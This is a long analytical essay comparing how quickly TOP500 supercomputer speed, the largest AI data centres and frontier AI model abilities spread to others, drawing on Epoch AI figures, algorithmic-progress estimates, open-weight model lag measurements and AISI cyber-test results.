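These estimates are rough. They assume that prices fell by the same percentage each year between a flagship and a small machine 17 years apart, but prices could have fallen quickly at first and slowly later. The estimates use nominal dollars, and adjusting for inflation changes the first column by less than a year. The only firm conclusion about the K computer is that its speed cost at most about 18 million dollars in November 2025, if KAIROS's funding covered the whole machine.

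The choice of 10 million dollars is also arbitrary. Doubling it would shorten each lag by about three years, and halving it would lengthen each lag by the same amount. Different sums can therefore make flagship speeds appear to spread quickly or slowly.

The difference between two leaders' lags is more informative, though, because it does not depend on the sum. The K computer's price lag is between 5 and 6.5 years longer than Roadrunner's. The K computer was eight times as fast as Roadrunner and arrived only three years later, so its speed was initially much further beyond an ordinary budget. If the entry level keeps growing at its rate since 2020, the K computer's rank lag will be about 24 years, nearly 13 more than Roadrunner's. About half of that increase would come from the jump in the leader's speed and the slower fall in prices, and the rest from the 500th machine's speed growing more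 slowly than the speed that the same money can buy.

### Why the two lags diverge

The price lag depends only on when one buyer can afford the speed, while the rank lag also depends on how much the owners of 500 machines spend, how often they replace those machines and what they buy.

Spending explains less about the lag since 2008 than one might expect. At Roadrunner's price per petaflop/s, the 9.0 teraflop/s needed to enter the list in June 2008 would have cost about $0.9 million. At KAIROS's price, the 2.57 petaflop/s needed in November 2025 would have cost $5.6 million, or $2.8 million if half of the funding is counted. Small machines may have cost more or less than Roadrunner for their speed in 2008, but a place on the list has probably become more expensive, even after inflation.

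CALMIP has kept the power consumption of its machines stable since 2014, when TOP500 listed its EOS system at 255 teraflop/s, nearly twice the interpolated entry level. KAIROS entered the list only 19% above the entry level at the time. CALMIP slid towards the bottom of the list even though its hardware steadily improved, presumably because other centres were buying bigger machines.

Most of that sliding must have happened before 2019. Since June 2019 the entry level has grown by 14% to 16% a year, depending on the end date, which is slower than the estimated 24% to 29% for speed per dollar. If prices fell steadily, a new machine just fast enough to enter the list cost 38% to 52% less in November 2025 than one in June 2019, but few organisations have taken advantage of this.

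Replacement cycles are part of the reason. CALMIP installed EOS in 2014, its successor Olympe in 2018 and KAIROS in 2025, and it plans to use KAIROS until 2031. Over a seven-year wait like the one between Olympe and KAIROS, the speed available for the same money grows more than fourfold at 24% a year, while the centre's own speed stays the same.

However, a longer replacement cycle delays the bottom of the list by a few years and then stops adding to the delay. Once every centre replaces its machine every seven years instead of every four, each new machine benefits from seven years of progress, and the average speed again grows as fast as speed per dollar. For the rank lag to keep falling behind the price lag, the cycles must keep lengthening, or buyers must spend less on the kind of speed that Linpack measures.

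KAIROS is an example of the latter. Its Intel servers draw three-quarters of the power but supply only 28% of the theoretical peak speed. CALMIP probably included them because many of its users' simulation programs were written for ordinary processors. If it had used all 186 kilowatts for servers like the ranked ones, KAIROS could have reached about 12 petaflop/s, which is faster than the K computer and would have put it in the top 200.

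The hardware comparison with Olympe suggests slower recent progress. CNRS says that KAIROS has 3.5 times the overall computing power of Olympe, its predecessor, and ten times the power for AI. Over seven years, a 3.5-fold increase is growth of 20% a year. If the overall figure refers to theoretical peak speed, it can be compared with the previous upgrade, in which Olympe had about five times the peak of EOS after four years, or growth of 49% a year. A small centre that wants a balanced machine may therefore face a slower fall in prices than the GH200 servers suggest, and disappointing hardware could explain part of what looks like reluctance to spend.

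Price still doesn't explain the K computer's long wait well. At KAIROS's price per petaflop/s, 10 million dollars buys about 4.6 petaflop/s, enough for roughly 315th place in June 2026, and 18 million dollars buys the K computer's speed, enough for about 222nd. The 278 additional machines needed to end that wait would cost at most about 5 billion dollars in total, less than Colossus's hardware alone cost.

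## How fast the largest AI clusters are matched

In September 2024 the Colossus site in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), reached the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than any other known site. By October 2025, 13.5 months later, ten sites were at least that large. On the TOP500, the tenth-fastest machine has taken five or six years to match recent top-ranked machines. AI companies catch up faster because they increase their spending quickly. The capacity is still very expensive, and the ten sites had only five owners.

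### How researchers count AI clusters

AI clusters have no equivalent of the TOP500, so researchers have to search for them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, plus 225 older ones. Each system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to training AI models and have at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI system at the time. The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster". According to Epoch AI, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract machine names from the articles, then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner and starting date.

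They based their growth rates on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 |

The top machine on the TOP500 grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, according to a study cited by Pilz and colleagues. The biggest contrast with the leading AI systems is in the number of chips, which grew 60% a year in those systems, while the number of sockets in new TOP500 machines grew only 7% a year after 2008.

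The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. This is a bigger problem for calculating a rank lag than for the growth rates. A rank lag requires knowing how many systems exceed a given size, whereas the growth rates depend on the largest systems, which attract the most publicity.

Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that covers whole data centres. Its staff work out each site's power from building permits, company statements and satellite images of the cooling equipment, and estimate how much computing that power could support. A site can include several buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other. By September 2026 the new dataset covered 86 sites with 44% of global AI capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

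A site is not quite comparable to a TOP500 machine. Its owner may divide it among many users or never link all its chips for one job, and the capacity figures are untested theoretical peaks at 8-bit precision.

### The largest sites in November 2026

In late November, Epoch AI tracked 99 sites. The five largest were all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing (MW) |
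|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Colossus 2 has nearly 15 times the capacity Colossus had in September 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI calculated the same rate in June 2026 from the record holders up to then. When its analysts randomly varied the data to allow for errors, most of the growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1.

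These estimates can change quickly. Days earlier, Epoch AI had listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 in power.

### Colossus and its successors

The June 2026 records include the date of each expansion at each site, so a lag can be measured the same way as for the TOP500. As on that list, the former leader counts as one of the ten sites.

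| Record holder | Date | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | First other site as large | Tenth site as large | Lag to tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first stage | September 2024 | 100,000 | March 2025 | October 2025 | 13.5 months |
| Colossus, second stage | February 2025 | 200,000 | June 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | October 2025 | none by June 2026 | over 11 months |
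| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 | 370,000 | December 2025 | none by June 2026 | over 7 months |

AI clusters hold first place only briefly. Another site overtook the second stage of Colossus after four months, and New Carlisle's first record lasted less than four months. El Capitan, by comparison, led the TOP500 for a year and a half.

By June 2026, seven sites had reached New Carlisle's 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two more were due to reach it by early October, and a tenth, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, in mid-November, which would make the lag about 17 months. Cedar Rapids was supposed to open with 990,000 H100-equivalents, but it was not among the five largest sites in late November, so it is probably late or smaller than planned. Another site may have become the tenth instead, because Epoch AI has added many sites to its records since June.

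For most sites, Epoch AI expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true capacity about 80% of the time, and within six months of the true date. A six-month error is large relative to a lag of 13.5 months. But if every site except Colossus had only two-thirds of its estimated capacity, the tenth site would still have reached 100,000 in late December 2025, making the lag just under 16 months. However, Epoch AI's June records covered only 26% of world capacity, and any large site missing from them would make the true lag shorter.

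Individual estimates can be much further off. The June records list Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, at 130,000 H100-equivalents, but a September version of the data, republished by Globaia (2026), lists it at 32,000. Zhangbei was not among the first ten sites to reach 100,000, so the correction does not change the lag.

Epoch AI's records are too incomplete to show when 50 sites had matched the first stage of Colossus. They list 25 sites that large by June 2026, or 24 without Zhangbei. Another 25 would need only 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total, and about 15 million were outside the records at the time, so 50 such sites may already have existed.

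The lag to 500th place will be at least about two and a half years if world capacity keeps growing at its recent rate. Five hundred sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would need 50 million in total. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025 and that buyers take about three months to install them. World capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, installed capacity would reach 50 million around March 2027. This gives a lower limit because it assumes that every AI chip in the world is at a site of exactly that size.

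### Summit as an AI machine

Summit, the TOP500 leader of June 2018, was also the fastest AI machine when the records of Pilz and colleagues begin in 2019. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each capable of 125 teraflop/s on AI work according to WikiChip, for a total of about 3.5 exaflop/s. By 2025 about 3,500 H100s could do the same. (Pilz and colleagues once give a figure ten times as high, which must be a slip, because they also say that Colossus, at 200 exaflop/s, was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.)

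Summit lost first place within four years, and by May 2022 at least two systems had overtaken it. Frontier started up that month with four times Summit's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI ranked it second, behind the Microsoft cluster used for GPT-4.

Ten clusters had passed Summit by November 2024 at the latest: Frontier, the GPT-4 cluster, Microsoft's Eagle, El Capitan, Colossus and five other sites in Epoch AI's records. The lag to tenth place was therefore at most 6.4 years, and probably much shorter, since the records miss many clusters from 2022 and 2023. By the same reasoning, the lag to 50th place was at most about eight years. In June 2026 the site records listed 39 working data centres with at least nine times Summit's capacity, and the TOP500 had 22 machines at least as fast as Summit on Linpack, though a few of those may be slower than Summit in 16-bit arithmetic.

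On the TOP500 itself, the 500th machine still has only about 2% of Summit's speed.

### Why the lag is shorter than on the TOP500

The TOP500's tenth place is a fairer comparison for the tenth AI site than its 500th place, because a higher rank always catches up with a past leader sooner. Titan, which led in November 2012, was still fifth five years later, so tenth place took more than five years to match it. Fugaku led in June 2020 at 416 petaflop/s, and the tenth machine had passed that speed by June 2026, so the lag was at most six years. Tenth place on the TOP500 therefore takes roughly five times as long to catch up as tenth place among AI sites.

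The lag formula shows where the difference comes from. It divides the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's capacity and a lower-ranked site's by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor at that lower rank. In June 2025, New Carlisle had 4.9 times the capacity of the tenth-largest site in Epoch AI's records. Over the next year, tenth place grew from 61,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 3.6. Dividing ln(4.9) by ln(3.6) gives 1.24 years, or 15 months, close to the 17 months that the building plans implied.

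The speed of the tenth-ranked machine on the TOP500 has grown by a factor of no more than 1.6 a year since November 2017, when the K computer held that rank. At that rate, closing New Carlisle's lead would have taken 3.4 years. Fugaku's longer lag implies that it started with a much larger lead, at between 15 and 20 times the speed of the tenth machine. AI sites therefore have a shorter lag both because they grow faster and because the largest ones start out closer together in computing power.

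The growth rate affects the lag even more further down the list. At its present growth rate, 500th place would take about 52 years to match LineShine. It would take 5.2 years if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as tenth place does among AI sites.

Most of the growth in AI cluster speed comes from spending. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by 1.9, so speed per dollar grew by about 32% a year, similar to the 24% to 29% between Roadrunner and KAIROS. If AI companies kept their budgets fixed, the speed of the tenth-place cluster could grow only as fast as speed per dollar, and New Carlisle's lead would take 5.8 years to close. AI sites would then catch up no faster than ordinary supercomputers.

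The price lag shows how much the speed of matching depends on budgets. Colossus's $7 billion of hardware included 200,000 chips, so the first 100,000 would have cost about $3.5 billion. If the price fell by a factor of 1.32 a year, that capacity would take about 21 years to reach $10 million, compared with around ten for Roadrunner's speed. In AI, ten sites matched the leader about twenty years before an ordinary buyer will probably be able to afford its capacity. On the TOP500, the price lag was shorter than the lag in matching the leader.

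Spending probably can't keep growing at this pace for long. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to cover the gap for a while, and in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

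Electricity could also slow growth. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if past trends continue, the largest system of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the money and chips are achievable but call the power requirement unprecedented for a single site. Companies might avoid this limit by training one model across several sites, in which case a ranking of individual sites would understate the computing power that the largest owners can use for one model.

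### Models trained on the scale of GPT-4

Another way to measure how fast AI computing spreads is to count the models trained with at least a given amount of computation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, 27 months later, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Like the count of sites, which includes several from the same owner, this count includes several models from the same developer.

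Hardware hardly limits the number of such models any more. Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed. At that rate, an H100, which peaks at about one petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, would need about 14 million hours to do the computation used to train GPT-4. In June 2026, even the smallest of the 39 working sites in Epoch AI's records could have done it in less than three weeks. All the sites together, which had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March, could have done it nine times a day, although their owners use much of that capacity to run models for customers.

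Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). The number of new models above each level rises every year. The 10^25 level also appears in European law.

By contrast, for models trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far, they expect only 14 to 16 new ones a year from 2025 to 2028, with no strong upward trend. Computation in the largest runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to research cited by Pilz and colleagues. At that pace, a record-breaking model drops out of this group after about 19 months. Many developers can therefore reach an old record while the number close to the current record stays small.

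Between 2019 and 2025, the leading company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. A company with a system a tenth as fast could therefore have carried out the largest known run of its time, but only if it had other computers for the experiments leading up to it.

### The cost of a training run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9 as reported by Pilz and colleagues. The hardware cost of a leading cluster has grown more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to training runs lasting 40% longer each year, so that each one uses up more of a cluster's life, and to developers spending more on research staff.

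The figures for Colossus allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. Its hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, or about a dollar an hour over an assumed working life of four years. Each chip's share of the site's 300 megawatts is 1.5 kilowatts, which adds 15 cents an hour if electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Training run | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of chips and power |
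|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's scale | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| All of Colossus for 100 days | 480 million | 7 × 10^26 | $550 million |

The hardware price could be wrong by a factor of three, the margin Pilz and colleagues give for their cost estimates. The figures also leave out buildings, staff and failed attempts. But a developer that wants to train on GPT-4's scale can rent the chips instead of buying a cluster. Renting would cost about $50 million even if the cloud company charged three times its own cost. That is too much for most universities but affordable for a large company or a well-funded start-up.

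Leading developers pay for more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that most of the computing it used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. The 2026 sum is about 90 times the estimated cost of running all of Colossus for 100 days. It also covers serving OpenAI's users, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of competing with the leading developers.

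### Owners and tenants

The first ten sites to match the opening stage of Colossus belonged to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI and Oracle. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owned 18 of the 25 sites that large. Excluding Alibaba's site, whose estimate Epoch AI later cut, the other owners were SpaceXAI, Oracle, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and the unidentified owner of a site in Malaysia. The records therefore show at most nine owners matching Colossus, which puts the lag to the tenth owner at more than 21 months, compared with 13.5 months for the tenth site. The lag to the tenth owner could be shorter if the records are missing an owner.

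Ownership of the world's AI computing capacity is just as concentrated. Five large American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to the TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

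The leading AI systems of governments and universities are smaller than those of companies and have grown more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year compared with 2.7. El Capitan, the largest public system in early 2025, was 22% as fast as Colossus. If these rates continued, a public system would match Colossus 2.4 years later, in mid-2027, when the leading company system would be about 11 times as fast as Colossus.

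Ownership is a poor guide to who trains the leading models, though. OpenAI and Anthropic owned none of the first ten sites to match Colossus, but by June 2026 one or the other was using eight of them. Google used the remaining two itself. Anthropic also uses both Colossus sites, which belong to its competitor SpaceX, and Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents capacity to Google too.

Renting lets more organisations use clusters of a size that was once the largest than own them, because one site can serve many customers in turn. It widens access to today's largest clusters much less, because a customer that wants most of a million-chip site for months needs billions of dollars and an owner willing to turn away other business. Epoch AI found that five AI developers represented the frontier of computing at the end of 2025, about as many as the large companies that owned most of the chips.

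Other sites can be far behind the leader in capacity even when the lag is short. When the tenth AI site matched the first stage of Colossus in October 2025, the largest site already had 3.7 times that capacity. By June 2026, when tenth place on the TOP500 had passed Fugaku's debut speed, the new leader, LineShine, was 5.3 times as fast. The lag was roughly five times as long on the TOP500, but the new leader's advantage was only about 40% larger.

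## How fast others match the abilities of frontier AI models

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Less than six months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which took about an eleventh as much compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Moonshot would still have come close with about a quarter of the compute.

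Linpack's rules ban methods that need fewer operations, so no machine can catch up on the TOP500 by using one, whereas AI developers may use any method that works. A company with a small cluster can train more efficiently, find better data or learn from a rival's model, and anyone can download a model that its developer has released. The owner of the largest cluster can still do the largest training runs, but others may soon match the resulting abilities.

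### Adding better methods to the formula

The cost of training a model to a given ability falls faster than the price of computing speed, because developers also need less computation each year. Let h be the factor by which computation per dollar grows each year, and a the factor by which the training compute needed for that ability shrinks. Training becomes N times cheaper after

time = ln(N) / ln(h × a)

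years.

The computation per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The yearly growth factor, h, is therefore about 1.41. If methods don't improve, a hundredfold fall in cost, say from $100 million to $1 million, takes 4.61/0.347, or 13.3 years. If methods also improve threefold a year, it takes 4.61/1.445, or 3.2 years.

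The second calculation depends little on the exact hardware trend. If computation per dollar grows by 32% a year, as it has for leading AI clusters, the two times become 16.6 and 3.3 years.

Two examples from the same paper allow a rough check of the formula. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. Assuming a threefold gain from better methods, the formula gives a factor of 4.2 a year, slightly faster than either example.

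### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023 that mainly covered pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each of 179 models an ability score and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 known results. (Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI, on a different scale.) They then assumed that ability C depends on training compute F as

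C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data, and only three families of Meta's Llama models supplied enough of them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

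Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

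The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, published a higher estimate the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. For each level of ability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute required fell sixteenfold a year on the median line, and sixtyfold on a subjectively weighted average. The author expected a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

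The table applies the formula to these estimates, with computation per dollar doubling every two years.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Time until training is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No gain, hardware only | 1 | 13.3 years |
| Low end of MIRI's interval | 2 | 4.4 years |
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 3.2 years |
| Most capable models | 6 | 2.2 years |
| Models with the best methods | 9 | 1.8 years |
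| MIRI's median | 16 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI's expectation | 20 | 1.4 years |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 1.0 year |
| High end of MIRI's interval | 200 | 0.8 years |

The sixtyfold figure is the hardest to defend. Its weights are subjective, and some of the fitted lines start from models such as xAI's Grok, which used so much compute for their ability that later models look like huge improvements. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author replied that three ability levels without such models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year. Critics there also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with more compute at each use.

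Lower estimates agree less closely than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of running models to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of this to better algorithms. Training costs could have fallen at a different rate.

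Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* doubts that "algorithmic" is the right word for the gain and attributes perhaps most of it to better training data. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. If data is the main cause, a latecomer needs good data as well as published methods. Even a twofold yearly gain, though, would cut the wait for a hundredfold improvement from 13.3 years to 4.4.

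### The lag of open-weight models

A former TOP500 leader falls to 500th place only after buyers have installed hundreds of machines at least as fast, but an AI ability can spread all at once, because one open-weight release makes it available to everyone with the hardware to run the model. The closest AI equivalent to the TOP500 lag is therefore the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, which users can access only through the developer.

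Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's leading model by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the earlier leading model in at least 5% of the samples.

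That test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's. The gap in scores supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

The wait is longer still when counted from a model's release, as the rank lag is for machines. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored within 0.1 point of it exactly eight months later, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it two weeks after that. This wait is longer than Epoch AI's figure because GPT-5 stayed at or near the top for some time after its release, and Epoch AI starts counting only when a significantly better model appears.

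The lag used to be longer. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independently run benchmark, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

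### Cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, matched a leading closed model from five months earlier.

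The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. One range takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind on this range.

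AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and it cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat them as quickly. Later that month UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports, but could not carry out the hardest attacks on the part of Chrome that runs website code.

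Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. It also gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which suggests that the lag is not limited to hacking. The research group Lyptus puts the hacking lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

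### On a gaming card

Models that run on home computers also catch up with frontier models quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The index of Epoch AI's research on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no newer measurement.

Linpack speed has reached consumer hardware far more slowly than AI abilities have. Dongarra's 2026 laptop is still slower than the TOP500 leader of 1997. Part of the difference is that the gaming card only has to run a model that somebody else has trained. Training a model on GPT-4's scale would take one H100 about 1,600 years, based on an estimate of 14 million H100-hours.

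Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

### What the benchmarks miss

Developers can train for public benchmarks, and makers of open-weight models appear to do so more than makers of closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may work less well than the originals.

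Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of tests matters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But it was well behind the American leaders on the government institutes' hacking tests.

A high score also doesn't mean that people can do valuable work with a model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that alarmed stock markets in January 2025. That is surely an overstatement, but the paper describes Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue. If this contrast is right, useful ability took about a year and a half longer to become freely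 available than the excitement over R1 suggested.

Finally, benchmarks can only cover models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true frontier may be further ahead than these figures show.

### Learning from the leader

A latecomer can train its model on many answers generated by the leader's stronger model, a method usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation takes surprisingly little data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

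Distillation preserves narrow abilities better than broad ones. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, almost as high as R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Based on several such cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese and open-weight developers have roughly a tenfold compute disadvantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

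Methods spread even without access to the model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also copy latecomers, especially those that publish their models. Even a latecomer that learned every detail on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

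These quantities give a rough prediction of the lag. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and each year its training runs grow by a factor c and methods improve by a factor a. It matches the leader's present model after ln(10)/ln(a × c) years. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's training compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026. At that rate, if methods improve sixfold a year, the lag is 10.7 months. If distillation also cuts the compute needed to a third, the developer has only a 3.3-fold gap to close, and the lag falls to 5.6 months.

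That lies within the measured range of four to seven months, but the inputs are so uncertain that other choices would fit nearly as well. For example, a threefold gain from methods gives 7.7 months. The calculation still explains why a tenfold disadvantage in hardware puts a developer only months behind, whereas on the TOP500 it means a lag of well over a decade at the current growth of the entry level.

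How far everyone else lags depends on whether the developers of open models keep releasing them, and they may not. Meta's chief executive called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was preparing to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the best of these companies stopped releasing their models, they would still catch up with the frontier, but everyone else would have to train their own models or pay for access.

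### Why the largest spenders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that abilities spread but still expect the largest spenders to keep their lead. They describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the largest budget, can train a more capable model for the same money. By the time a university can afford to train a model as capable as an earlier leading one, the leading developer has used the same cheaper hardware and better methods to train a stronger model.

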